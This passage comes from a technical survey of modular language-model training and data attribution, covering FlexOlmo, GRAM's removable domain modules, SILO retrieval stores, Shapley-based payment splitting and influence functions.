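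The router sample is a more basic obstacle because it requires gathering examples from every domain in one place. A hospital that had fine-tuned its expert on 200,000 questions and answers about patients would have to hand over 10,000 of them. FlexOlmo's optional tuning avoids this by using public documents that resemble the private ones.

Owners can also address the problem by adjusting their own parts before the merge. *DistMoE* (Singha, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images. After training its expert as in FlexOlmo, each owner adds a small linear adapter to the expert's output, then trains the adapter and its two router rows on its own data, optionally mixed with public data. An extra penalty pushes the difference between the private and public experts' outputs towards the same bell-shaped distribution for every owner, so that no expert's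 output is much larger than another's. The owners then send in their parts, and the merged model uses the average of their public router rows. No one pools private examples, though Singha and colleagues point out that this is not a formal privacy guarantee. Averaging the public rows also creates a small version of BAR's removal problem, because each owner's contribution stays in the average until someone recalculates it.

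### The cost of replacing the public model

FlexOlmo and BAR both tie every expert to one public model. A new public model would represent text differently, so the old experts would not work with it. *Train Separately, Merge Together* acknowledges that upgrading the public model currently means retraining all the experts. FlexMoRE's adapters have the same limitation, since each one stores changes to the old public weights.

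This reduces the savings from separate training. Suppose that training on one domain takes one unit of compute and that eight owners join one after another. Retraining a single model on all the data each time takes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 units, while training each expert once takes 8. Replacing the public model after all eight have joined takes another 8. If the developer replaced it every time an owner joined, the total would be 36 units, with no saving over retraining a single model.

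The owners would also have to coordinate, which separate training otherwise lets them avoid. For a FlexOlmo model with seven private experts, the retraining would take at least 12,600 GPU-hours across seven organisations, each of which would need its data, hardware and legal permission when the retraining happened. A hospital whose permit had expired could not retrain, so its contribution would be lost with the old model even if it had never asked to leave.

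Developers therefore have a reason to keep an old public model longer. BAR took its newer code and tool-use data from the OLMo 3 release, but the model card, Ai2's *BAR*, lists every model in the series as built on OLMo 2.

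## GRAM: data with missing or uncertain domain labels

FlexOlmo and the systems built on it assume that someone has already sorted the text into domains, with each document in one domain and each domain belonging to one owner. Ordinary text often doesn't fit this assumption. A forum post may include half a news article that the publisher still owns. A research paper may contain code under a separate licence. A page from a web crawl may be a copy with nothing to show who wrote it.

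Better labelling solves only part of the problem. Even with an accurate "forum" label, the publisher's words would still go into the forum's expert, where the publisher could not withdraw them. Labels are also expensive, so developers of large corpora rely on classifiers, which make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Most classifiers also label whole documents, so they miss a paragraph of biology in an article about something else.

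GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) trains one model with a removable module for each domain, and it can learn from documents that have no domain label. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed it at AE Studio with Anthropic and describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They wanted to restrict dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, to trusted users, not to protect data owners.

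### DEMix: one expert per label

DEMix, the 2021 design that Branch-Train-Merge improved on, was trained as if every domain label were correct. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave every layer eight feedforward experts, one per domain, and each document's label determined which expert processed it. The label was the dataset the document came from.

These labels were too rigid for mixed sources. When the largest model used only the expert that matched the label, its perplexity on Reddit comments was 30.6, compared with 28.4 for an ordinary model. Its perplexity was also worse on news and general web pages. The team then used the model to estimate the domain from the text itself. The estimate for Reddit comments was about 80 per cent Reddit, 11 per cent general web and 8 per cent news. Weighting the experts by such estimates lowered the perplexity on Reddit to 28.1.

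Removing an expert worked fairly well. In a smaller model, it raised average perplexity on the expert's domain from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of a model retrained without that domain. But Gururangan and colleagues do not guarantee that the model has forgotten the domain, because the shared attention parameters and embeddings were also trained on it.

DEMix also has no general-purpose expert, so an expert for a small domain has to learn ordinary English from that domain's text alone. Roland and colleagues tested DEMix on two million children's stories, with separate experts for four topics and one expert for the other 44. On the four topics, it was only as good as an ordinary model that had completed 18 per cent of its training, and on the other 44, one that had completed 25 per cent. They attribute this to the lack of a shared core. That explains the results on the four topics, but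 the expert for the other 44 had plenty of text to learn from.

### Which weights learn from which text

GRAM has a large feedforward part in each layer, the core, which processes every token. Beside it is a small module for each special domain. The layer's output is

y = C(x) + m₁·A₁(x) + m₂·A₂(x) + … + mₙ·Aₙ(x)

where C is the core, A₁ to Aₙ are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no router. During training the labels determine which modules are on, and afterwards whoever runs the model decides.

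The training method builds on gradient routing. After each batch, training calculates a gradient, which specifies how much to adjust each weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking parts of the gradient according to the data, so that a given text can change only certain weights. GRAM applies the idea as follows, with the settings from its main experiments:

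| Type of batch | What is on | What the batch changes |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core and, in a fifth of batches, one random module | Everything that is on |
| Text labelled as virology | The core and the virology module | The module every time, and the shared weights in half of the batches |
| Unlabelled text | The core and all the modules | Everything |

The shared weights are the core, the attention parts and the embeddings. The random module in the first row trains the core to handle general text with or without a module on.

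The second row matters for opting out because half of the virology batches in the main experiment changed the shared weights, and those changes remain after someone deletes the module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes these weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text, but that was true only for the other half of the batches. GRAM therefore falls short of the strict standard for removal that an untuned FlexOlmo model meets. Its developers instead judge removal by whether the remaining model performs like one never trained on the domain.

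### The 800-million-weight experiment

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its prediction error falls during training. If another model finishes with the error that the ordinary model had reached 60 per cent of the way through, the other model's compute ratio is 0.60. A ratio of 1 means the two models predict equally well. For a removed domain, a lower ratio is better. A ratio of 0.60 on virology doesn't mean that the model retains 60 per cent of the virology knowledge, because even a model that has never seen a virology paper can predict many of the words in one.

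The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text (web pages, code and research papers). The training data also included 40 million tokens from each of four special domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code because it is rare in ordinary training data. Each domain's module had 49 million weights.

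Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with two main alternatives. For the first, filtering, they trained five models from scratch, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one special domain each. For the second, they trained a model on general text, froze it, and then trained a separate low-rank adapter for each domain. Data owners could train these adapters on their own premises, since the frozen model contains nothing from the special domains and each adapter needs only one domain plus some general text.

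GRAM and the adapters both performed about the same as filtering did on general text, on the domains they kept and on the domains they removed, using a fifth of the computation. So with accurate labels, pooling the data gained almost nothing over training the adapters separately. GRAM also needed to train on the special domains three or four times as often as the ordinary model did to perform this well, because a training shortcut diluted its modules' updates.

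In the experiment with children's stories, stricter isolation removed topics more thoroughly but weakened the model on the topics it was meant to keep. When text on the four special topics never changed the shared weights, the compute ratio was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on kept topics. When it always changed them, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 1.04. Even the strictest of these settings would leave some traces, because the shared weights still trained alongside the modules on general text.

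### Half of the labels missing

To test the effect of missing labels, the team used 400-million-parameter models and deleted half of the labels at random. Filtering and adapters have no separate way to handle unlabelled text, so the unlabelled half of the virology papers went into the general training data. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module active.

The team then removed all four special domains. GRAM's compute ratio on those domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the other two, so GRAM's low score on the removed domains doesn't come from damage to the whole model.

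This is the best evidence that a module can hold knowledge from data that wasn't labeled for it. If half of a publisher's articles had slipped into a web crawl without labels, deleting the publisher's separately trained adapter would leave the model with most of what it had learned from those articles. Deleting a GRAM module might remove much of it. However, the test measured how well the models predict a type of text, not whether they still contained any particular document.

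The labels in this test were also unusually easy to work with, because the gaps were random and every remaining label was correct. In practice, the articles on a publisher's own website would all have labels, while passages quoted on forums would have none. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues list label errors that follow such patterns as an open question. The test also didn't show the effect of wrong labels, which may do more harm than missing ones because they cause the wrong module to be trained.

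The team also changed GRAM's proportions here because the original sizes did not work well. They reduced each module from 10 per cent of the ordinary feedforward width to 1.25 per cent, and the core to 95 per cent. A developer who didn't know how many labels were missing would have to find suitable sizes by trial and error, using a reliably labelled test set.

### Absorption, the proposed explanation

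Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption. The virology module first learns virology from labelled papers. When the model later trains on an unlabelled virology paper, all the modules are on, but the theory is that the paper mainly changes the virology module because it already specialises in such text. Deleting that module would then remove what the model learned from the paper.

The idea comes from earlier experiments. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that, in most of its layers, the word "California" could affect only one position in the list of numbers that represents each token. They restricted no other word this way. After training, the words most closely associated with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

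Shilov and colleagues measured the effect with children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to confine Spanish to a small group of weights, but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted those weights, their model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Their model had read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, so the leakage into the rest of the model was equivalent to training on less than one per cent of them. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

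They also checked which weights unlabelled text would change. Spanish text produced much larger updates to the Spanish weights than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. This check also used a model trained with perfect labels, so it shows how a finished specialist responds to unlabelled text, but gives only indirect evidence of how one forms when labels are missing.

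Absorption is therefore plausible, but Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether it would hold up under direct investigation in GRAM. Spanish and English are also easy to tell apart, whereas a publisher's article and a forum user's summary of it share most of their words. No one has tested whether a module would absorb one of those and leave the other.

### Combining modules, relearning and scale

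Four modules allow sixteen combinations, from none to all four. With all four on, GRAM predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone, even though training on labelled data had never used more than one module at a time. But when the team added all four separately trained adapters to the frozen model at once, performance fell in every domain. Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference. Data owners may therefore not be able to train adapters independently and simply add them up. FlexMoRE uses a router to choose and weight its adapters, which may avoid some of the interference.

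GRAM also worked with more domains. As the number of special topics in the children's stories rose from 4 to 20, the compute ratio stayed at about 0.9 on retained topics and between 0.65 and 0.74 on removed topics.

To see whether removed knowledge was really gone, the team fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a removed domain, as an attacker might. GRAM and the adapters resisted about as well as filtering. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text, lost most of its effect. A smaller version of this test on the children's stories shows the pattern:

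| Method | Removed topics | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

An attacker with much more text could partly restore the knowledge even in a model trained on filtered data, because training on virology papers would teach it virology.

The team also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more data for the larger ones. GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general language, which any text can teach, while large ones also learn specialised knowledge that general text doesn't contain. The ratios are relative, though, and they note that larger models still do better than small ones on the removed domains.

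The evidence is weaker for the largest models, those with 2 and 5 billion weights, because the team trained each only once. The 5-billion-weight GRAM model also did better on virology than intended, because the team had fixed the training shortcut but kept the extra virology text. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

### A label for every article, or no labels at all

GRAM's modules each cover a broad domain, so they are little help when a single author or patient objects to the use of their data. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) treated each of Wikipedia's roughly six million articles as a separate source. Each layer of their model has 500 shared units, which learn from all the training data, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determines a random selection of 100 units from the pool, and only those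 and the shared units are active when the model trains on that article.

The model stores facts that appear in only one article mostly in that article's 100 units, and facts that many articles repeat in the shared units. To simulate withdrawing an article, the team ran the model with the units of the most similar other article instead. The model lost most of the facts unique to the withdrawn article and kept those found elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article.

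The method needs a known source for every document, so it doesn't help with text of unknown origin. Permanent deletion is also difficult because articles share units. With six million articles and 100 units for each, every unit in the pool serves about 75,000 articles. Deleting one article's units does little harm, but by my calculation, deleting those of 80 random articles would remove almost two thirds of the pool. After more than a few withdrawals, the operator would have to keep the weights and only stop using the withdrawn articles' selections of units.

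EMO, a model from Ai2 and the University of California, Berkeley, doesn't use domain labels. Wang, Bhagia and Min argue in *EMO* (2026) that such labels are ambiguous, hard to obtain and a source of human bias. Their model has 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer. For each training document, the router picks a pool of experts and sends every token in the document to experts from that pool. Texts on similar subjects gradually come to use similar pools.

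The resulting groups of experts can work without the others. When EMO kept only the quarter of its experts most relevant to a subject, it scored about one percentage point lower on exam questions in that subject. With an eighth, it scored about three points lower. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model lost about 10 points with a quarter of its experts and 15 with an eighth. When Wang and colleagues grouped text by the experts EMO used to process it, they found clusters such as health, news reporting and American politics.

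These groups don't necessarily match data owners, so removing one has the same drawback as removing a cluster's expert in c-BTM. EMO could help a user who wants a small medical model, but it gives the hospital no way to withdraw.

### Better handling of labels, but only with pooled data

GRAM can handle missing labels because it trains on all the data together. An unlabelled virology paper can change the virology module only if both are in the same training run. In FlexOlmo, if the public text contains a stray copy of a hospital record, the public model learns it before being frozen, and the hospital's expert cannot absorb it.

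To use GRAM, the hospital would have to send its records to whoever runs the training. A module would then control who can use what the model learned from them, but the records would already have left the hospital, and half of the labelled batches would have changed the shared weights. Merging the parts at the end would not help, because the core and the modules have to be trained together from the start.

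The code host is a better candidate, since its customers' files are already on its servers. It could train a GRAM model there, with one module for each large customer, and turn a module on only for engineers who have access to that customer's code. The unlabelled text would be files that programmers had copied between projects without the licence notices. The host would still need customers' permission to train on their code, and would have to tell them that deleting a module does not remove everything the model learned from that code.

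## SILO and attribution-based control: tracing outputs to their sources

A publisher whose articles helped to train a model may want credit or payment when an answer draws on them. Deleting the publisher's FlexOlmo expert would end its contribution but would not show which answers the expert had already shaped. The most exact record so far of the sources behind an answer comes from *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023). Its system trains the model's weights only on text with few legal restrictions and puts all riskier text in a store that the model searches while it runs. Five of the paper's seven authors later worked on FlexOlmo.

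### Licences that require credit

Min and colleagues sorted text by what its licence demands, and collected the three most permissive tiers as the Open License Corpus.

| Tier | Examples | Condition of use | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain | Court decisions, old books | None | 31 |
| Permissive software licences | Code under the MIT or Apache licence | Include a copy of the licence | 68 |
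| Attribution licences | Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, many research papers | Credit the creator | 129 |
| Everything else | News, recent books, most web pages | Permission, or a legal exception | – |

More than half of the corpus is in the tier that requires credit. A journalist who quotes Wikipedia can give credit with a link, but it is much less clear what a language model would have to do. On one reading, it should list the sources that contributed most to each output, and nobody knew how to produce such a list from trained weights. Min and colleagues therefore left this tier out of their main experiments. They kept the software tier, although they call it debatable whether the duty to copy the licence applies when code is used as training data.

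This caution made the model worse. A model with 1.3 billion weights trained on the first two tiers had an average perplexity of 17.3 on fourteen kinds of text, while Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text, had 11.4. The two models scored about the same on court documents and old books. The gap was widest on news, emails and web pages, which the permissive tiers hardly cover.

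### Two ways to look text up

To close that gap, Min and colleagues tested two kinds of store. The nearest-neighbour method works one token at a time:

1. Run the model over the stored text. For each token, save the 2,048 internal numbers that represent the text before it, together with the token itself.
2. When the model is writing, compare the numbers for the current text with the saved ones and find the closest matches.
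3. Let each match vote for the token that followed it, with closer matches counting more.
4. Mix the votes with the model's own prediction.

The probability of a next token y is

P(y) = λ·P_model(y) + (1 − λ)·P_store(y)

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and P_store(y) is the share of the votes that went to y. A match at distance d has a vote of exp(−d). (The paper prints −d without the exponential, which would favour the most distant matches. The earlier method it follows uses the exponential.)

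Suppose the text so far is "The doctor gave her", and only three stored passages are close enough to matter. A news article and a textbook, both at distance 1, continue with "aspirin", and a leaflet at distance 2 continues with "heparin". Their votes are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14, so the store gives "aspirin" a probability of 0.84. If the model's own probability is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, the result is 0.05 + 0.42 = 0.47. The operator can see that 0.05 of this came from the model's weights, 0.21 from the article and 0.21 from the textbook.

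The other method, retrieval in context, finds a whole passage and places it in front of the user's text, so that the model reads both. Min and colleagues chose the passage with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. Both methods lowered perplexity on text that the weights had not been trained on:

| Test text | Weights alone | With retrieval in context | With nearest neighbours | Pythia |
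|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

Nearest neighbours closed 91 per cent of the average gap to Pythia, and retrieval in context closed 27 per cent. The comparison favours the model with the store, because for each kind of text the team filled the store with up to a billion tokens from the same source as the test, while Pythia had no store and would also have improved with one. Both methods also made the model much slower. The team swapped parts of the system for Pythia's and found that most of the remaining gap came from the model's own predictions, and little from its ability to find similar passages.

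The ranking of the two methods probably doesn't hold for current models, which are far larger and much better at using passages in their context. In-context retrieval is now the usual design for systems that cite web pages or a user's files.

### Why a lookup can name a sentence

In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts the next word in a passage from the sixth Harry Potter novel that mentions a mass breakout from a prison. The correct word is "Azkaban". The closest match in the store is a sentence from the fourth novel, in which a character recalls being sent to Azkaban without a trial. The system can display that sentence because the store keeps every passage separate and the vote comes from one identifiable entry.

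All of an expert's training documents change the same weights, so it has no separate record of each document. It may output that Azkaban is a prison, but it has no entry that identifies the source.

Removing text from the store is just as direct. When one of the seven Harry Potter books was missing from the store, average perplexity on that book was 12.9. When all seven were missing, it was 16.5, close to the 17.4 of the weights alone. A data owner can withdraw a single sentence this way, whereas a FlexOlmo owner has to retrain an expert.

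The votes still don't measure how much difference a source made. If the publisher withdrew its article in the aspirin example, the textbook would take over most of its vote, and the probability of "aspirin" would fall only from 0.47 to 0.42, although the article had supplied 0.21. With retrieval in context, the record is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model was given the passage, which may not have affected the output.

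SILO's main weakness is that the operator holds the text. To add its records to the store, a hospital would have to hand them over, and the model might copy them word for word. Min and colleagues note that a store does not remove the need for permission to use copyrighted text. They suggest that owners might agree to a store more readily than to training, and that the operator could pay them each time their text contributes to a prediction.

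### The Common Pile

SILO's other component is a model trained only on permissive text, and such models have since become much stronger. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected about 7.6 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, nine times as much as the Open License Corpus. They accepted any licence that lets people use, change and share a work for any purpose, which excludes those that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

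Much of the work was checking whether the licences were genuine. Sometimes people republish a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant, which the paper calls licence laundering. A web corpus can also carry an open licence that covers the collection but not the documents in it. Kandpal and colleagues dropped several popular datasets because of such problems, including a collection of Hacker News discussions that Min and colleagues had counted as permissively licensed. For web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched for Creative Commons notices and then checked the thousand largest sites by hand, because a notice often applied only to a picture on the page.

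They trained two models on the result, each with 7 billion weights. After a trillion tokens of training, the model called Comma beat models of the same size and training length on more than half of the benchmarks, and did especially well on code and exam questions. It was weaker on everyday common sense, probably because blogs and hobby sites rarely carry open licences. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, was better on most tests.

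A corpus like this would make a good basis for a public model. Because it is published, the hospital and the publisher could search it for copies of their own text before joining, which a reliable opt-out requires. But the Common Pile includes the attribution tier that Min and colleagues had avoided, and careful licensing settles only which text a developer may collect, not how the finished model should credit it. Kandpal and colleagues note that crediting sources is fairly simple for anyone who redistributes the documents, while tracing a model's predictions back to the documents behind them is still a research problem.

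### The case for attribution-based control

OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, argues for building models around their sources in its position paper *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*. The paper argues that training data is scarce because owners who share their data must let it support every prediction the model makes, including ones they would object to, so most refuse. Under attribution-based control, users would choose which sources an answer relies on, and data owners would choose which answers their data supports.

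OpenMined traces the loss of attribution to addition. Both 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 make 7, so someone who sees only the 7 can't tell which numbers were added. Training adds contributions together at every step. Keeping the numbers side by side, as (1, 6), preserves both the information and its origin.

Some mixing is still necessary, because a model has to learn grammar and arithmetic from all its text at once. OpenMined argues that this is harmless because nobody owns English grammar, and that only knowledge from particular sources needs to stay separate. To separate the two, it proposes differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a trained model. Patterns that appear in many sources would pass through the limit into shared weights, while whatever appears in only one source would stay in a section for that source.

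*Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, by Trask and Strahm, turns this into a policy proposal in which the American research agency DARPA would fund a prototype. It compares the payments to the royalties a musician earns each time a song is played. OpenMined itself estimates that people write about 3,500 times as much text each year as the largest training sets contain, though much of it is private email and messages. The paper's title rests instead on an estimate of 180 zettabytes for all the world's digital data, which is the wrong comparison for language models.

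Trask and Strahm also overstate how ready the technology is. They write that mixture-of-experts models naturally divide into parts that different people can own, but this is true only if someone trains the parts separately, as in FlexOlmo, which they also cite.

### How far FlexOlmo supports the three hypotheses

Despite its title, the OpenMined paper says that its design depends on three assumptions that still need testing.

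**General separability** is the idea that privacy filters can separate common knowledge from knowledge specific to a source. FlexOlmo provides no evidence for this because it has no such filter, and its parts differ only in who trained them. The public model contains any fact that appears in public text, however rare, and the hospital's expert learns ordinary medical vocabulary along with whatever is unique to the hospital. The Wikipedia model of Ghosal and colleagues comes closer, since facts from a single article mostly ended up in that article's own units, but it didn't use a privacy filter either. A filter could also reduce accuracy. OpenMined reports that differential privacy lowered it from 98.3 to 90 per cent in an early test on handwritten digits.

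**Source-specific separability** means that the source-specific part can be divided further, with each owner controlling its share. FlexOlmo is good evidence that this division is possible, because each expert depends on only one private dataset before any router tuning. But it gives owners less precise control than OpenMined wants. Whoever holds the merged model decides when to use each expert, and an owner cannot approve one question and refuse the next.

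An owner could gain that power by keeping its expert on its own server, but FlexOlmo's design makes this slow. The expert has a part in each of 32 layers, and each layer depends on the previous layer's result, so generating a token could require 32 trips across the network. At 20 milliseconds per trip, that adds 0.64 seconds per token. Averaging the outputs of complete models, as in Branch-Train-Merge, requires only one exchange per token.

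**Source-specific synthesizability** means that sections from different sources can be combined efficiently. FlexOlmo is partial evidence that this is possible. It achieved most of the gain from pooled training, but it had at most seven private experts and ran at least half of its experts for every token, so the result provides little evidence that the approach would work efficiently with hundreds of owners.

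FlexOlmo also adds sources together. Merging keeps the experts' weights separate, but when the model runs, each layer sums the outputs of the chosen experts. The operator could log each expert's output separately in the first layer. From the second layer on, however, every expert's input already includes that sum, so there is no simple way to divide its output between the data owners. SILO's nearest-neighbour method adds only at the end, when it computes the final probability, and each source's share of that probability can still be identified.

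OpenMined's preferred design is therefore closer to SILO than to FlexOlmo. In federated retrieval, which OpenMined lists as one approach for its Syft software, each owner keeps a searchable store on its own premises. Each store receives the question and answers only if its owner's rules allow it, and a secure process combines the replies. This would fix SILO's main weakness, because the hospital's full archive would stay in the hospital. A reply can still reveal part of a record, however.

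### What a router weight shows

FlexOlmo's router can record which experts processed each token and with what weight. Shi and colleagues used such records to study which experts each kind of text activates, but they did not measure how much each active expert changed the output.

An expert's weight can be very different from its effect on the output. In the earlier "discharge" example, the hospital's expert had a weight of 0.52 and the public expert 0.48. If both experts produce the same numbers M for that word, the layer's output is 0.52·M + 0.48·M = M, which is what the public expert would have produced alone. The record would attribute more than half of this output to the hospital, even though its expert did not affect it. This could easily happen, because every private expert starts as a copy of the public one.

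An expert with a small weight can also be decisive if its output is large or if it changes which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. A router weight is therefore evidence that the model used an expert, but measuring the difference the expert made requires running the model without it.

### Splitting a payment between two experts

Suppose a public model scores 40 on some test. Adding expert A alone raises the score to 46, adding expert B alone raises it to 44, and adding both raises it to 47. The experts' owners have together added 7 points and want to divide a payment accordingly.

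The obvious method is to remove one expert at a time and credit it with the drop in score. Removing A lowers the score from 47 to 44, so A is credited with 3 points. Removing only B lowers it from 47 to 46, so B is credited with 1. Together, these credits account for only 4 of the 7 points.

The missing points come from overlap. A adds 6 points alone and B adds 4, but together they add only 7 instead of 10, so 3 points' worth of knowledge is in both datasets. When either expert is removed, the other still supplies those 3 points, so neither dataset gets credit for them. The same would happen to two newspapers that print the same agency reports. If their archives were identical, both would get no credit at all, because removing either one would not change the model's score.

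The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the owners could have joined:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 6 | 1 |
| B, then A | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The shares now add up to 7. Each owner receives what only it can supply (3 for A and 1 for B) plus half of the 3 points they have in common. For n owners the formula, as *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives it, is

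φ(A) = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S with A) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S of the other owners, |S| is the number of owners in the group, and v is the model's score with that group's experts. The fraction is the chance that exactly the owners in S have joined before A, if the order is random.

Removing one expert at a time can also give owners too much credit. Suppose A and B each added 1 point alone but 7 together, because some questions need both. Removing either would lower the score by 6 points, so the two owners would claim 12 in total. The Shapley value would give them 3.5 each.

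FlexOlmo suits this calculation unusually well because the operator can find v for each group by switching off the other experts and rerunning the test. With an ordinary model, the operator would have to train a new model on each group's data. Seven private experts form 128 groups, which is manageable for an occasional test. Fifty would form about 10¹⁵, so the operator would have to estimate the average from a sample. Crediting every answer separately would multiply the work further. *MaxShapley* (2025), which presents a faster method for crediting the sources behind search answers, describes ordinary Shapley calculations as too slow for that use. The router adds another complication because, strictly, it should be tuned separately for each group of experts.

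Shi and colleagues published too few combinations of experts to calculate any contributor's share, because the only expert they removed was the one for news. The participants in a real scheme would also have to agree on which test to use. Most of FlexOlmo's gain came from mathematics and code, so a news publisher would earn very little under a test like FlexOlmo's, however many people used the model to read about current events.

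An owner could also cheat by entering an identical copy of its expert under another name. If A's owner did this, the copy would add nothing to any score, but B would join before both A and its copy in only a third of the possible orders, instead of before A in half of them. B's share would fall from 2.5 to 2, and A's owner would collect 5 instead of 4.5. An agreement would need a check for duplicates, which is hard when nobody may look at anyone else's data.

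If the publisher earns 2.5 points, even a fair split doesn't show which article or journalist earned them, because v is defined only for whole experts. Extending v to articles would require retraining the expert on different selections of them. The publisher could divide the money by word count or readership, but that would be a business decision, since neither measures how much an article contributed to the model. Naming the expert also doesn't satisfy a licence that requires credit. The author of MIT-licensed code wants their own notice reproduced, and the code host's expert contains the work of thousands of authors.

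### Finding text that matches an output

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two aims in tracing an output to individual documents. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support what the output states, while contributive attribution establishes how training data shaped the model's behaviour. For example, a newspaper article can confirm an answer that the model learned from another source.

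The links in current chatbots are corroborative. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI*, a July 2026 article, explains that some systems give each retrieved passage an identifier and cite the passages that support a claim, while others write the answer and the supporting quotation together. An answer may draw on several sources, including training data, but list only one. The article also cites a finding that more than 30 per cent of answers from leading search-enabled models named no source.

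For training data, the simplest method is to look for identical wording. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that also occur in a model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Split the answer into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training text. A sorted index of the whole corpus makes this fast.
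3. Adjust the ends of each run so that it doesn't break a word.
4. Discard runs that lie inside longer ones.

This can reveal that an answer repeats a known sentence, but small changes defeat it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. It did well on fragments of seven tokens. On fragments longer than fifteen tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name interrupted the match. Programmers and models both routinely rename variables when they copy code.

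Searching by meaning handles rewording better but is still unreliable. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, trained nine models on them, and asked questions that only those articles could answer. They also made decoys that matched a real source's topic and style but lacked the facts needed for the answer. The best existing search method placed a correct source in its top ten in 37 per cent of cases, and a ranking model trained to reject the decoys did so in 52 per cent. Even in this small, closed collection, an auditor who read the top ten documents would miss the source nearly half the time. The method is designed to find documents that support an answer, not to show what caused it.

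### Estimating what caused an output

Influence functions address the causal question without retraining. They estimate how the model's error on a given output would change if a training document had counted slightly more or less:

influence of d on q = g(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(d)

Here g(q) and g(d) are the gradients for the output and the document, and H describes how the weights interact. A document gets a high score if it pushes the weights in the same direction as the output. The number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ for one FlexOlmo expert with 4.3 billion weights, so practical methods use a rough approximation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a search for similar training text instead of this score, because inverting H was not feasible for a model as large as the one it describes.

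The approximations work badly when several documents contain the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on invented functions, such as one that always returns the same value, so that they knew which documents had taught each fact. They counted how many of the true sources each method ranked at the top.

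| Method | One document per fact | Fifty documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | About 0.9 | Below 0.1 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 |

TRAK and EK-FAC are two leading approximations. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero, where 1 is perfect. BM25, the keyword search used in SILO, did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name. These results are discouraging for data owners who want to be paid, since the most useful facts usually appear in many places.

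Yu and colleagues also found part of the cause. Only a few tokens in a training document contain the fact, and the usual methods average over all of them. The standard gradient for a token is also scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so a fact the model has learned well, with p at 0.99, adds almost nothing to the score. Removing that factor and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of true sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test it rose from 0.01 to 1.00. These results come from a small collection of artificial facts with one-word answers, added to an already trained model, and give little reason to expect the same gains on a trillion tokens of ordinary text.

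Other recent work instead starts from a model's output and traces it back to training documents. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train one copy of the model towards an output and another away from it, then check which training documents each copy now predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods but still call the general question of attribution a fundamental open problem.

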